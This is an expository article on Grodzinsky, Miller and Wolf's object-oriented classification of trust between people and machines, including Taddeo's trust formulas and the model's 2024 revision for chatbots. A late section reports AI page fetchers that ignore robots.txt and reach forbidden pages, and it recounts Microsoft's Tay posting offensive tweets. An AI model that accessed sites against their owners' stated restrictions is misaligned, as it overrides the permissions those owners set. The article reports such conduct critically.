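# Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf's object-oriented model of trust and e-trust

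## Trust, reliance and Taddeo's account of e-trust

The object-oriented model of trust classifies trust relations in which either party may be a person or a machine. Three computer scientists at American universities developed it: Frances Grodzinsky (Sacred Heart University), Keith Miller (University of Missouri–St. Louis) and Marty J. Wolf (Bemidji State University). The name comes from object-oriented programming, in which a programmer defines a general type and then narrower types that inherit its features. In a 2010 conference abstract, Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf objected that writers confused the discussion by using "trust", "e-trust" and "reliance" inconsistently, and they sought terms precise enough to advise software developers. They had already defined an artificial agent in *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008). *Developing Artificial Agents Worthy of Trust* (2011) presented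 the full model, and a handbook chapter, *Trust in Artificial Agents* (2020), discussed the philosophy of the subject. *Generative AI and Its Implications for Definitions of Trust* (2024) revised the model for chatbots.

Since 2008, Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf have defined an artificial agent as something nonhuman that acts autonomously, interacts with its surroundings, and changes its own behaviour depending on its internal state and how those interactions go. Wolf and colleagues explain that "autonomous" means only that the agent operates for long stretches without human supervision. A program that shops online for its owner and changes its choice of sellers as results come in would qualify.

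People rely on many things that they do not trust. Someone who relies on an alarm clock may be disappointed if it fails, but has not been betrayed. The example is from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, which reports the philosopher Annette Baier's view that trust, unlike mere reliance, leaves a person open to betrayal. Parents who leave a child with a babysitter are open to betrayal in this sense. Most philosophers treat trust as reliance plus a further element, such as the trustee's goodwill or a moral commitment, but they disagree about what that element is. Mere reliance means depending on something to work as expected, without attributing goodwill, choice or responsibility to it.

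E-trust is trust in digital environments. For example, a buyer on eBay shows it by paying a stranger before the parcel arrives. *The case for e-trust*, by Taddeo and Floridi, extends the term to any trust that involves artificial agents. Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf use it only when the parties interact through a digital channel, so a person who trusts a robot in the same room does not e-trust it.

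### Nissenbaum's doubt

The eBay buyer may not trust anyone. Helen Nissenbaum, in *Securing Trust Online* (2001), listed what normally prompts people to trust one another and found much of it missing on the internet. Offline, people go by a person's record, reputation, dress and manner, and by familiar roles such as airline pilot. They also trust more easily in settings where betrayal becomes public and is punished, where stories and upbringing condemn it, and where safeguards protect victims, as the rules on liability for credit card fraud do.

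Online, participants can hide who they are, and without a lasting identity their past behavior cannot be linked to them. Bodily signals also disappear. Nissenbaum mentions a thirteen-year-old from New Jersey who bid $3.2 million in eBay auctions in 1999, including on a van Gogh sketch. Roles such as bulletin-board moderator have no settled duties, and nobody can be sure which norms apply. Nissenbaum concluded that for most participants "the most rational stance may be one of caution and reserve."

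Critics of Nissenbaum's argument have tended to state it more strongly than Nissenbaum did. In *The case of on-line trust*, Turilli, Vaccaro and Taddeo present Nissenbaum as holding that a person online cannot trust at all, which goes further than advising caution. Nissenbaum also limited the essay to trustees with intentions or interests, chiefly people and institutions, and used "confidence" for trust in computer systems, so the essay's doubt about online trust does not directly concern machines.

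Their reply is still useful. They imagine a rice seller and a customer at the end of the eighteenth century who have never met and deal only by letter. After years of good business, the seller ships before payment and the customer pays without checking the rice. If that is trust, then trust does not need physical contact. An eBay account can play the same part as the letters because it keeps one identity over time and accumulates a record of past dealings, whoever its owner is offline.

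The reply is weaker on social pressure. Turilli and colleagues rely on a questionnaire in which the psychologists Yamagishi and Kikuchi compared Japanese and American citizens and found more trust among the Americans, whose society they took to be less tightly structured. On this reading, strong norms produce assurance, and trust grows where norms leave people uncertain. But eBay's ratings publish each betrayal, and the betrayer loses future business. Publicity and punishment are both on Nissenbaum's own list of conditions, so the example suggests that designers can build social pressure into an online market, but it gives little support to the idea that trust could exist without such pressure.

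### Trust as a risky decision

Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf took their working definition from the philosopher Mariarosaria Taddeo. Taddeo's *Defining Trust and E-Trust* (2009) surveys about twenty years of theories to prepare for a new one. It starts with an older theory by the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who saw trust as a decision that depends on familiarity, expectation and risk.

Luhmann (2000), in *Familiarity, Confidence, Trust*, illustrates the element of decision in trust with a person who may or may not buy a used car that turns out to be a "lemon". The buyer can avoid the risk by going without the car. Someone who leaves the house each morning without a weapon has weighed no alternative, and Luhmann calls that attitude confidence. When things go wrong, a person who trusted regrets the choice, while a person who was merely confident blames the outside world.

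The sociologist Diego Gambetta treats trust as the trustor's estimate of how likely the other party is to do what the trustor needs. Taddeo objects that this and several rival theories cover only the trustor's beliefs, and so leave out how trust affects the parties' behaviour and why anyone should trust at all.

### The score and the threshold

Taddeo's 2010 paper *Modelling trust in artificial agents* offers an account meant to fill both gaps. It starts from a simplified case, a network of interacting artificial agents that are fully rational, meaning that they have consistent preferences and always choose the option they most prefer. Taddeo leaves people out at first for a practical reason. Human beings decide to trust on economic, emotional and other grounds that shift with the circumstances, while an artificial agent gets its criteria from its designer or learns them under rules the designer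 set.

Before it trusts, such an agent works out how trustworthy the other one is. It takes the actions that the potential trustee has performed toward a similar goal and divides the successful ones by the total:

trustworthiness = successful actions ÷ all actions toward a similar goal

It then trusts only agents that score above a threshold. Suppose the task is to deliver data intact and the threshold is 0.9. An agent with 92 successes in 100 attempts scores 0.92, so the others will trust it with this task. They will not trust one with 88 successes, which scores 0.88.

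The designer can fix the threshold, or the agents can set it at some level above the average performance in the system. The threshold also has a minimum, which depends on how well the trustor could do the work alone. An agent that fails in 12 cases out of 100 when it does the work itself has no reason to delegate it to one that fails in 15 if the gain is the same.

An agent's trustworthiness score applies only to a particular kind of task. In Taddeo's example, an agent is trustworthy for collecting data about a user's recent purchases but untrustworthy for protecting that user's privacy. A trustor therefore could not use the 0.92 above to judge whether the same agent keeps the data confidential.

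An agent that has done nothing yet has no successes and no attempts, and zero divided by zero is undefined, so there is nothing to compare with the threshold. Taddeo accepts that in a system of purely rational agents, nobody trusts a newcomer. A newcomer and another agent may still deal with each other, as Crusoe and Friday did at first, and e-trust can emerge later if the results are good. Taddeo also holds that trust is possible between agents that meet only once, which is common in such networks, because the record covers the trustee's dealings with everyone. A stranger can consult it much as a user consults a shared rating of a website. Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf lean toward the opposite view in one of their six principles, which says that less information about the trustee means that more trust is required.

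The ratio is a crude measure because it ignores the length of the record. An agent with one success in one attempt scores a perfect 1.0 and beats the agent with 92 in 100. Even a score based on a hundred attempts is imprecise, since an agent whose true success rate is 0.9 would succeed 92 or more times by luck about a third of the time. To use the score, a developer would at least have to set a minimum number of trials, which the definition does not include.

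### A property of a relation

Taddeo locates e-trust in the change in how the trustor acts once it has chosen a trustee. The trustor is an agent with a goal, and the trustee is another agent that can perform actions that serve that goal. If the trustor chooses to reach its goal through those actions, and rationally selects the trustee for its trustworthiness, then the relation between them acquires the property of minimising the trustor's effort and commitment in reaching the goal. Taddeo defines e-trust as this property.

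When a buyer A purchases a good g from a seller B, the purchase is a first-order relation because it holds between the agents. E-trust is a second-order property because it applies to that relation. Taddeo writes this as T(P(A, B, g)), where P is the purchase and T is the e-trust that affects how the purchase goes. E-trust lets the buyer delegate without supervising, instead of having to spend time looking into the seller before paying. Taddeo (2017) gives an everyday example in *Trusting Digital Technologies Correctly*, in which Alice tells Bob that the grocery store down the road is closed. Their conversation is the first-order relation, and Bob's trust in Alice changes what follows from it, since he looks for another shop without walking over to check.

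Taddeo argues against treating trust as a second relation, T(A, B), alongside P(A, B, g), because T(A, B) specifies no task. It would mean that A trusts B for anything at all, so anyone who trusted a seller on eBay would also have to trust that seller to be a good lawyer. An opponent might say that A trusts B in general to be an honest seller. Taddeo replies that this only widens the range of T to all the sales between A and B, and that T still applies to the sales.

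The argument rules out treating trust as a two-place relation, but not as a three-place one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers commonly analyse trust as "A trusts B to do X", which already allows someone to trust a seller in a sale without trusting the seller in a courtroom. The second-order definition does let us compare the same purchase with and without trust, and locate the difference in the effort that the trustor saves. Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf worked from the 2009 survey but did not adopt this definition. The first principle in their abstract makes trust simply a relation between A and B, though the second ties it to a goal.

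### Measuring e-trust by supervision

If e-trust saves effort, then the effort still spent should reveal how much e-trust there is. Taddeo turns this thought into a formula:

y = (1 − 2x)³

Here y is the level of e-trust, from 1 to −1, and x is the share of the trustor's resources, such as time and energy, that goes to supervising or replacing the trustee. A trustor that uses a tenth of its resources this way has x = 0.1, so y = 0.8³ = 0.512. At x = 0.5, y = 0, which Taddeo calls neutral. At x = 0.9, y = (−0.8)³ = −0.512, which is e-distrust, and the trustor is close to doing the job itself.

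The exponent represents all the other factors that affect the relation, especially how friendly the context is. Taddeo allows other odd powers, with higher ones for friendlier contexts. An even power would turn distrust into trust by making negative values positive. The table compares the cube with the fifth power.

| Share of resources spent, x | E-trust with power 3 | E-trust with power 5 |
|---|---|---|
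| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.512 | 0.328 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | −0.512 | −0.328 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 |

Taddeo says that a higher power gives a lower level of e-trust for the same resources, but this holds only for x between 0 and 0.5. The idea is sensible, since even slight supervision is a sign of doubt where there is little danger. Above 0.5, however, a higher power raises the level toward zero, so a trustor that spends nine tenths of its resources on watching its partner counts as less distrustful in a friendly place than in a dangerous one. By Taddeo's reasoning, it should count as more distrustful.

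Taddeo stipulates the formula rather than fitting it to data. She gives no reason to prefer a cube to some other falling curve, and figures such as 0.512 are meaningful only for ranking cases. The formula also omits the trustworthiness score, so two trustees with scores of 0.91 and 0.99 are equally e-trusted if their partners watch them equally closely.

### From machines to people

A model that covers people as well as machines needs a looser definition than this. Taddeo develops one by comparing two bank customers. One has read reviews of the bank, met an employee and seen every bill paid on time. The other picked a bank at random because he would rather take a high risk than think about the choice. Both delegate the payment of their bills to their bank without supervising it, so for Taddeo both trust it. The general definition therefore requires only that the trustor consider the trustee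 trustworthy and that the relation be advantageous for the trustor. The grounds for that judgement and the kind of advantage can vary from case to case.

The broader definition can be used to identify an instance of trust, but no longer to determine whether that trust was wise. It covers both the network's rational agents, which trust only what has earned it by a known standard, and people like the careless customer, who trust without applying any standard.

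## The model: six principles and eight kinds of trust

A definition of trust that covers both the careless bank customer and the rational network agent includes very different relations. In *Developing Artificial Agents Worthy of Trust*, Grodzinsky and colleagues sorted these relations with an object-oriented approach, which programmers use to organise code.

### Classes, subclasses and instances

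A class is a general type, which a programmer defines by listing what everything of that type has. Oracle, which maintains the Java programming language, teaches the idea with bicycles. A class called Bicycle might record a speed and a gear. Mountain bikes, road bikes and tandems are narrower types, or subclasses, and Bicycle is their superclass. Each subclass inherits everything in Bicycle, so the programmer writes only what is special to it, such as a tandem's second seat. Subclasses can have their own subclasses. Dev.java's *What is inheritance* describes the result as a hierarchy, with the most general class at the top and more specialised ones near the bottom.

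An instance is one particular case of a class, such as a green tandem in a shop window, standing still in third gear. The class is like a blank form that is filled in for each instance. Every bicycle's form has a box for the gear, but the entry varies between bicycles.

### The six principles

Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf put TRUST, in capitals, at the top of their hierarchy, where it includes every kind of trust among people and machines. They drew six principles from Taddeo's 2009 survey and hold that all six apply to every kind of trust. They first listed the principles in the 2010 abstract, with notes on what each means for a machine, and repeated them with small changes in the 2011 article.

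1. TRUST is a relation between a trustor and a trustee. Either can be human or artificial.
2. TRUST is a decision by the trustor to delegate something that matters to it in reaching a goal. A machine "decides" by following if-then-else instructions. For example, if a seller's rating is above 95 percent, then it places the order, or else it looks for another seller.
3. TRUST involves risk. The less the trustor knows about the trustee, the higher the risk and the more trust it needs. The authors expect a machine to represent risk and trust as numbers, or at least as explicit categories, but they do not expect such precision from people.
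4. The trustor expects to gain. If the trustor is a machine, the expectation may be its designer's, or the source code may state it, or both.
5. The trustee may or may not know that the trustor trusts it. A person may have had no chance to find out, and a machine may be unable to know anything in the human sense.
6. Good outcomes encourage the trustor to go on trusting. A designer can program this cycle explicitly, or it can be implicit in the data of a neural network, a program that learns by adjusting its numerical connections.

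These notes allow a machine to be a trustor without any claim about its inner life. Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf study behaviour that would appear to an outside observer to be based on trust.

The versions of the model differ on how much a machine must do to count as trusting. The 2010 abstract requires some computation of the probability that the trustee will behave as expected. The 2011 article requires only that the machine be designed on the assumption that this probability is high. A program that always orders from the same shop because its programmer thought the shop dependable therefore trusts the shop under the 2011 wording but not under the 2010 wording. Wolf and colleagues returned to the 2010 wording in 2024.

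### Face-to-face trust and e-trust

The first version of the model divides TRUST into two subclasses. Face-to-face trust requires the parties to be physically close, and e-trust develops through a digital channel. Features the two share belong to TRUST itself, such as social norms and references from other people, which often influence trust online and offline.

The channel determines the subclass, regardless of whether the parties are people or machines. If a robot speaks to someone in the same room, any trust between them is face-to-face trust, because they are close together and the robot communicates by sound. If the same robot telephones the person, any trust between them is e-trust. Closeness alone does not seem to be enough for face-to-face trust. Two robots that stand side by side and exchange radio signals are using a digital channel, so by the same reasoning their trust would be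 e-trust.

Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf consider the division ethically significant, partly because digital media bring their own risks. But a robot met in person also lacks some of what makes meeting a human informative. Nissenbaum's list of what prompts trust included a person's dress and manner. A robot's designer determines its manner, so seeing and hearing the robot may reveal little about how it will behave.

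### Eight classes

The expanded version classifies trust by whether the trustor is human, whether the trustee is human, and whether the channel is physical. These three yes-or-no features give eight classes, each with a three-letter code. The first letter is for the trustor and the second for the trustee (H for human, A for artificial), and the third is for the channel (P for physical, E for electronic).

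| Class | Trustor | Trustee | Channel | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHP | Human | Human | Physical | A child trusts her mother to feed her |
| HHE | Human | Human | Electronic | A buyer on eBay trusts a seller to send a parcel |
| HAP | Human | Artificial | Physical | A patient trusts a robot to help her out of bed |
| HAE | Human | Artificial | Electronic | A traveller trusts an online agent to book a flight |
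| AHP | Artificial | Human | Physical | A warehouse robot trusts a worker to load it correctly |
| AHE | Artificial | Human | Electronic | A shopping agent trusts a seller it deals with online |
| AAP | Artificial | Artificial | Physical | A robot trusts another robot that uses sign language |
| AAE | Artificial | Artificial | Electronic | One web bot trusts another to supply correct data |

The 2010 abstract names two aspects of trust, the means of communication and the identity of the agents. *In AI We Trust Incrementally* (Ferrario, Loi and Viganò, 2019) explains that these give eight classes rather than four because identity counts twice, once for each party. A heading in the abstract refers to nine classes, but the abstract does not list them. The ninth is presumably TRUST itself.

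Traditional trust between people who meet in person is one of the eight classes, and six of the eight involve at least one machine. Each class covers trust in one direction only, because the definition does not assume that trust is mutual, as Wolf and colleagues note. If a person and a robot in the same room trust each other, the analyst records both HAP-trust and AHP-trust. A friendship that begins in person and continues by email combines HHP-trust and HHE-trust. Groups are harder to classify because the code has no letter for a company or a committee, although Grodzinsky and colleagues planned to let either party be a group.

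### Filling in the context

In the first stage of the analysis, the analyst names the class. In the second, the analyst describes the socio-technical context of the parties' relationship, and then that of their communication. These descriptions can be as complex as the case requires. Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf compare the first stage to defining a subclass and the second to creating an instance and adding information to it.

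Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf use two cases of HHP-trust to show how trust varies within a class. A three-year-old trusts her mother to feed her, and a forty-year-old employee trusts her employer to pay her. The employee probably has a contract and could look for another job, while the child has neither protection. Communication also varies within a class. A video call and an email are both electronic, but only the call lets the parties see each other's faces.

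Small children are a difficult case for principle 2, which makes trust a decision. Ferrario and colleagues point out that people commonly say small children trust their mothers, but that it is hard to credit a small child with a sophisticated belief about trustworthiness. They therefore define "simple trust" as a willingness to rely on someone without seeking further information, which requires no such belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Trust* also says it is uncontroversial that trust can be unconscious or tacit.

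Grodzinsky and colleagues accept that a child's trust appears instinctive, or "decided" (their quotation marks) before anyone can give reasons for it. They also observe that people who search with Google rarely make a conscious decision to trust it. If "decision" covers both cases, it means little more than acting in a certain way. If it means a deliberate choice, the child does not have TRUST, and their own example falls outside their model. A shopping program with one line of if-then-else code satisfies principle 2 more clearly than the child does.

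### Buying a used car

The 2011 article is subtitled "Would You Buy a Used Car From This Artificial Agent?" In an invented example of how the classes apply, Dana wants a used car and enters her budget on the website of a shopping agent that can search, negotiate and pay a deposit. Her trust that the agent will spend her money sensibly is HAE-trust.

The agent finds a car that Tom, a private seller, has advertised. It checks Tom's ratings, exchanges messages with him and then relies on his description of the car. This is AHE-trust. The authors discuss a similar program that buys goods on the web and should consider a seller's reliability as well as the price.

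The agent also negotiates with a dealer's bot and accepts the bot's statement that another car has had only one owner. This is AAE-trust if the bot adapts to its dealings. A bot that only gave prices from a fixed list would not meet the authors' definition of an artificial agent. The bot also trusts that Dana's agent has authority to pay, which is AAE-trust in the other direction.

Dana prefers Tom's car and goes to see it. When she believes Tom's statement that it has never been in an accident, she has HHP-trust in him. When he hands her the keys for a test drive, he has HHP-trust in her.

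One purchase therefore involves at least six relations of trust, in four classes. Separating them shows how the evidence changes. The agent had only ratings and messages to go by, while Dana can observe Tom's manner and look under the bonnet. But if she went to see him only because the agent recommended him, she is still trusting the agent too. If the car turns out to be faulty, she can ask whether the agent misjudged the ratings or Tom lied to her in person.

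The codes do not record what each party trusts the other to do. Dana may trust the agent to find a fair price but not to protect her bank details, and both questions concern HAE-trust. The codes also omit the stakes, how much one party trusts the other, and whether the trust is deserved. Trust in Tom belongs to the same class whether or not he is honest. The code AAE refers only to the two programs, so it leaves out the dealer, the business that profits from one of them. The authors added developers to their diagrams in 2024. An analyst could put all these details in the socio-technical context, but the 2011 article does not list what to include there, so much of the analysis depends on the analyst's judgement.

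### A relation with a goal

Principle 1 on its own describes a relation with no task named. Taddeo rejected this kind of relation, but did not direct the objection at the object-oriented model.

Principle 2 answers most of the objection by tying the relation to a goal. Together, the two principles describe a three-place relation, T(A, B, g), where g is the goal. Ferrario and colleagues also use a three-place analysis, and they note that it allows broad trust, since A may trust B with a wide range of tasks.

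This solution excludes some cases that philosophers want to count as trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Karen Jones's objection that three-place analyses leave out "basal trust", a basic kind of trust that terror often undermines. Someone who crosses a crowded station without fear may have basal trust in the strangers there, but has delegated nothing to them.

Principle 2 also omits the main point of Taddeo's second-order definition, that trust changes how an interaction proceeds. Suppose Dana delegates the purchase to the agent and then checks every message it sends. She trusts it under principle 2, because she has delegated something in pursuit of a goal, but she may well distrust it by Taddeo's measure, under which supervision counts against trust. Adding "without close supervision" to principle 2 would bring the two accounts closer.

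### How much trust a stranger needs

Principle 3 seems to conflict with Taddeo's rule that rational agents trust nobody who lacks a record. Grodzinsky and colleagues discuss Taddeo's score but do not compare it with principle 3.

The two positions are compatible if principle 3 concerns how much trust it would take to go ahead, rather than how much the trustor has or ought to have. A small calculation can make this reading precise. Suppose that Dana gains $1,000 if Tom's car is sound and loses $4,000 if it is not. If p is the probability that the car is sound, then buying it pays on average only when

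1,000p > 4,000(1 − p)

which means that p must be greater than 0.8. If the evidence supports a probability of 0.9, the agent can justify the purchase on the evidence alone. If the evidence supports only 0.6, there is a gap of 0.2 between the confidence that the agent needs and the confidence that it has grounds for. A buyer who goes ahead anyway fills the gap with trust. Principle 3 describes the size of the gap, while Taddeo's rational agents refuse to fill it.

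On this reading, the two accounts use "trust" for nearly opposite things. Taddeo's agents trust most readily when the trustee's record is strongest, which is when principle 3 requires the least trust. A developer who stored both quantities in a single variable called "trust" would confuse a good record with a lack of one. In practice, Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf side with Taddeo, since they expect artificial agents to base decisions about trust on reputation and past performance.

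Principle 3 also needs a correction, because more information does not always mean less risk. If the agent learned that Tom had misled five earlier buyers, it would know more about him, but the probability supported by the evidence might fall to 0.3, widening the gap to 0.5. Favourable information narrows the gap, which fits principle 6, since each good outcome is favourable information about the trustee.

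### What human trust inherits

Besides the six principles, Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf place six attributes in the superclass: reliability, transparency, predictability, identity, measurement and testing. They conclude that developers must address each one in a way that suits the interactions their agent will have. Because every subclass inherits these attributes, trust between two people has all six as well. But they also hold that the formal nature of software makes possible a kind of transparency that people cannot have. They do not explain how to reconcile the two claims.

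The answer depends on what an attribute is. If "transparency" means that the trustee is transparent, then human trust inherits a property that Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf say people cannot have in the same way. But the attribute may only record how transparent the trustee is. Its value can then be high for a program with published code and low for Tom, without contradiction. Their advice to suit each attribute to the type of interaction favours this second reading. On that reading, however, inheritance provides only a list of questions to ask about each kind of trust, and no facts about any of them. Some of the questions fit people badly. For example, a child trusts its mother without anyone first testing her the way software is tested.

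The list fits machines better because the authors compiled it with machines in mind. Empirical researchers had studied benevolence, honesty, competence and predictability as attributes of trust. The authors kept predictability and treated competence as reliability. They replaced benevolence and honesty, which they considered unimportant in a machine though possibly important in its designer, with identity and transparency. They placed the new list at a level of the model that also covers human trust. Benevolence and honesty would fit naturally lower down, as extra attributes of the four classes with a human trustee: HHP, HHE, AHP and AHE.

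### A hierarchy or a table

Adding those attributes would be awkward in a simple hierarchy. The four classes with a human trustee include two kinds of face-to-face trust and two kinds of e-trust. To define benevolence only once, a programmer would need a new class for trust in humans. HHP-trust would then belong both to that class and to face-to-face trust. Some languages permit this, but Java allows each class only one direct superclass, as Oracle explains. Three independent features fit more easily into a grid like the authors' diagram, which has two rows for the channel and four columns for the pairs of parties.

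The eight subclasses also add very little. A tandem subclass, by contrast, must describe the second seat. The authors hold that each kind of trust has characteristics that distinguish it from the others, but the ones they specify are mainly those already given by its three-letter code, and a table could record these just as well. Wolf and colleagues allow other definitions of trust to replace the six principles, which would leave the eight codes unchanged.

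The programming analogy is more useful at the two ends of the hierarchy. Any claim about the superclass must hold for all eight classes, so one counterexample shows that it is too general. The three-year-old is such a counterexample if principle 2 requires a deliberate choice. At the other end, the distinction between a class and an instance is a reminder that two cases with the same code may have little else in common. In 2010 Grodzinsky and colleagues claimed only the "modest goal" of describing and analysing trust more precisely, and a table used with these two rules would largely achieve it.

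## What the model asks of developers, and its revision for generative AI

In 2011 Grodzinsky and colleagues complained that research focused on artificial agents and the people who encounter them, even though the people who design and deploy the agents are "crucial to any discussion of e-trust". The attributes in the model's superclass become duties for these developers.

### Boringly predictable agents

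Software can change far more abruptly than a person. A program that rewrites its own code could do so several times during one conversation. Grodzinsky and colleagues see the least danger in a program that runs on the user's own secure computer and never alters itself, since earlier experience with it remains a good guide. The danger grows when many people use one agent that can change without their knowledge, whether it alters itself or its developer upgrades it. They may keep trusting it because of behaviour it no longer shows. Grodzinsky and colleagues therefore ask whether developers should announce such changes, and whether there will always be an effective way to do so.

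Changes to an agent also make it hard to say which agent a user trusts. Suppose a developer had upgraded Taddeo's agent, which scored 0.92 over 100 attempts, after the first 90. If the old version succeeded in 87 of those and the new one in 5 of the last 10, the combined score would still be 0.92, even though the current agent has failed half the time. Users need to know the agent's identity and version history to avoid judging the new version by the old one's record. Developers have a commercial motive to win trust and could do it by deception, but being open about versions is an honest way to earn it.

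More complex programs tend to have more faults and so be less reliable. Developers sometimes add complexity to make an agent seem human, hoping people will feel comfortable with it. Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf expect this to backfire if the agent becomes less dependable and harder to understand. They also warn that an agent's apparent autonomy can hide its developers' role, though they remain responsible for what it does.

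Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf use a refused loan to illustrate the need for transparency. A lending agent that has learned from data collected during a deep recession turns down an applicant. At best, the applicant can appeal to a person, but at worst the agent's decision is final and based on a neural net's analysis that would be difficult or impossible to explain. They want developers to make an agent's criteria and decision processes accessible to people, or at least to make each decision traceable so that someone can investigate it afterwards. If the criteria are a trade secret, the company could disclose them to a regulator or an outside consultant.

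Self-modification makes all of this harder to check. A developer can test a program before release, but those tests may no longer apply once the program has rewritten itself. Grodzinsky and colleagues therefore preferred "boringly predictable" agents, and wanted developers to restrict self-modifying code and limit the use of neural nets.

This preference fits awkwardly with their definition of an artificial agent, which includes adaptation. But they count even a change in a variable's value as adaptation. A shopping agent that lowers a seller's rating after a late delivery adapts in this sense without changing its code.

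Today's leading AI systems are neural nets, which the 2011 advice would have limited. A system whose connection weights stay fixed after release follows part of that advice, because it does not rewrite itself in use, but it still lacks the readable criteria that the loan applicant needed.

### Who obeys robots.txt?

Grodzinsky and colleagues cite the robots.txt file as evidence that people already trust artificial agents. Website owners use it to tell bots, such as the crawlers that collect pages for search engines, which pages to avoid, but compliance is voluntary. Sun and colleagues found the file on more than 38 percent of the websites they examined in 2007, and reported 2.2 million such files in 2008. Grodzinsky and colleagues infer that millions of owners expected at least some bots to comply.

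The numbers are weaker evidence of trust than they appear. Posting the file takes almost no effort, and an owner may post it with little hope that bots will comply, as a gardener may put up a "keep off the grass" sign because people keep walking on the lawn. An owner who leaves sensitive pages open, with only the file to keep bots away, takes the kind of risk that trust requires, but we cannot identify these owners by counting files. Posting the file can even be a sign of distrust. *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots* (Deck, 2026) describes publishers that now refuse bots by default.

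Where website owners do trust bots, they may be trusting the people behind them. Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf suggest that owners first trusted the programmers and then extended this trust to the programs. They also mention owners who tried to shame the people who deployed disobedient bots, which makes sense only if people are to blame.

Recent measurements also show how much an AI system's behavior depends on its maker. In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) studied fetchers, the programs that open web pages when a user asks an AI system a question. They set up two websites, put a separate tag in the addresses they gave to each company's system, and logged every request. Anthropic's fetcher had requested robots.txt within the hour before 99.9 percent of its page requests. The researchers saw no robots.txt requests from OpenAI's fetcher and none that they could attribute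 to xAI's.

These results match what the companies say. Anthropic says its bots respect robots.txt, while OpenAI says "robots.txt rules may not apply" because a person initiates the fetch. xAI's documentation does not address the matter. Its fetcher also appears as an ordinary web browser, so a site owner cannot identify it by name, which is the identity problem that worried Grodzinsky and colleagues.

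Chen and colleagues allowed every bot on their own sites, so they could tell from their logs which fetchers read robots.txt, but not which would obey a refusal. Still, a fetcher that never reads the file can comply only by accident. TollBit, which sells content licensing and bot monitoring and so has a commercial interest in the problem, has figures on actual refusals. According to PPC Land's *15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached disallowed URLs, TollBit finds* (2026), about 15 percent of the AI page fetchers that TollBit identified in Europe reached forbidden pages in the first half of 2026. Southern (2026) reported in *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT's Fetch Bot* that ChatGPT's fetcher was among those that reached sites closed to them. The best available clue to whether a fetcher will obey a site's robots.txt is its maker's policy.

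### From Tay to revised principles

In March 2016 Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot that learned from its exchanges with the public. Microsoft shut it down in less than 24 hours because it posted racist, sexist and antisemitic tweets. In an earlier paper on the case, Wolf, Miller and Grodzinsky had argued that developers take on an extra burden of care when their software learns directly from the public. Wolf and colleagues opened their 2024 paper with Tay and then asked whether their definition of trust still suited chatbots built on generative AI.

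They identified four assumptions that may no longer hold, about how much people trust one another by default, whether a party can tell humans from machines, whether a machine represents risk and trust explicitly, and how the expectation of gain enters into trust.

Their example of default trust is a professor who once knew students by their handwriting and by what they wrote in class. In an online course, a chatbot may have written the essay, and the "student" may not be a person. The professor might reasonably distrust every student until evidence shows otherwise. Checking takes time and energy, so the professor loses what Taddeo considers the point of e-trust, which is to save effort.

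Wolf and colleagues left principles 1, 2 and 6 as they were and revised the other three:

3. The link between risk and information stays, but a machine may only appear to make decisions. It need not contain a number for trust, or any explicit programming that someone could practically examine.
4. A machine's expectation of gain may also come from its training data, or from what it "learns" after release.
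5. A human trustee may be unsure whether the trustor is a person or a machine. A generative AI trustee may be aware of no individual at all, and may only react according to a mathematical model of behaviour.

The new principle 3 is more realistic about neural nets, but it conflicts with principle 2, which still requires a machine to estimate how likely the trustee is to behave as expected. A chatbot computes probabilities for the words it produces, but perhaps nobody can find among them an estimate of how likely a seller is to deliver. If trust requires that estimate, many chatbots do not trust anyone, but if the appearance of a decision is enough, principle 2 needs revision too.

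The reason for adding training data to principle 4 is also doubtful. The principle concerns what a trustor expects, but the authors' argument, that anyone who trusts a trained agent implicitly trusts its data, concerns the agent as trustee. They admit they do not know whether training data contribute to an expectation of gain, and include the data until there is evidence either way. None of the revised principles covers default trust.

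### The uncategorized agent

Wolf and colleagues added the uncategorized agent, written "?", to represent a party that the other party cannot identify as human or artificial. This addition increases the number of e-trust classes from eight to twelve.

| Class | Trustor | Trustee | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| H?E | Human | Uncategorized | A customer trusts a help desk that may be a chatbot |
| A?E | Artificial | Uncategorized | A shopping agent trusts a seller that may be a bot |
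| ?HE | Uncategorized | Human | A bidder that may be a bot trusts a private seller |
| ?AE | Uncategorized | Artificial | A visitor that may be a bot trusts a booking agent |

The classes overlap because H and A describe what a party is, while the question mark describes what the other party does not know. If the help desk is in fact a chatbot, the customer's trust is both HAE-trust and H?E-trust. The scheme also has no class for two strangers who are each unsure what the other is. A clearer scheme would keep the original eight classes and record separately what each party believes about the other.

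The revised model also adds two elements behind every trusted artificial agent. D stands for the agent's human developers, whether individuals, groups or companies, including the people who clean and label its data and those who build the agent into a larger system. T stands for the raw training data. In the diagrams, a solid arrow links D to the agent because humans always have a part in creating it. The arrow from T is dotted because not every agent needs training. Another dotted arrow runs from a human trustor to D because people may trust developers without being aware of it.

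D and T appear only where the trustee is artificial. When a shopping agent decides whether to trust a human seller, the diagram does not change, although the agent's developers chose or shaped the signs it uses to judge people. Grodzinsky and colleagues recognised in 2011 that this choice raises questions of justice. An honest seller with few ratings could lose business because of it. Under the revised principle 4, a machine's expectation of gain also comes from its designer and its data, so there is good reason to add D and T behind artificial trustors too.

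### The $25 million call

An employee of a multinational corporation sent $25 million after others on a Zoom call assured him that the transaction was legitimate. Everyone else on the call was a deepfake, an AI-generated imitation of a real person. Wolf and colleagues call this misplaced H?E-trust. The employee thought he was dealing with people through a video link, which would be HHE-trust, but he was unknowingly trusting whoever had developed the fakes.

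D would cover the makers of the deepfake software and the fraudsters who used it on the call. T would presumably include recordings of the people the fraudsters imitated. Adding D and T helps an investigator look beyond the faces on the call to the people responsible for them. These additions could not have helped the employee, who did not know that an artificial agent was involved.

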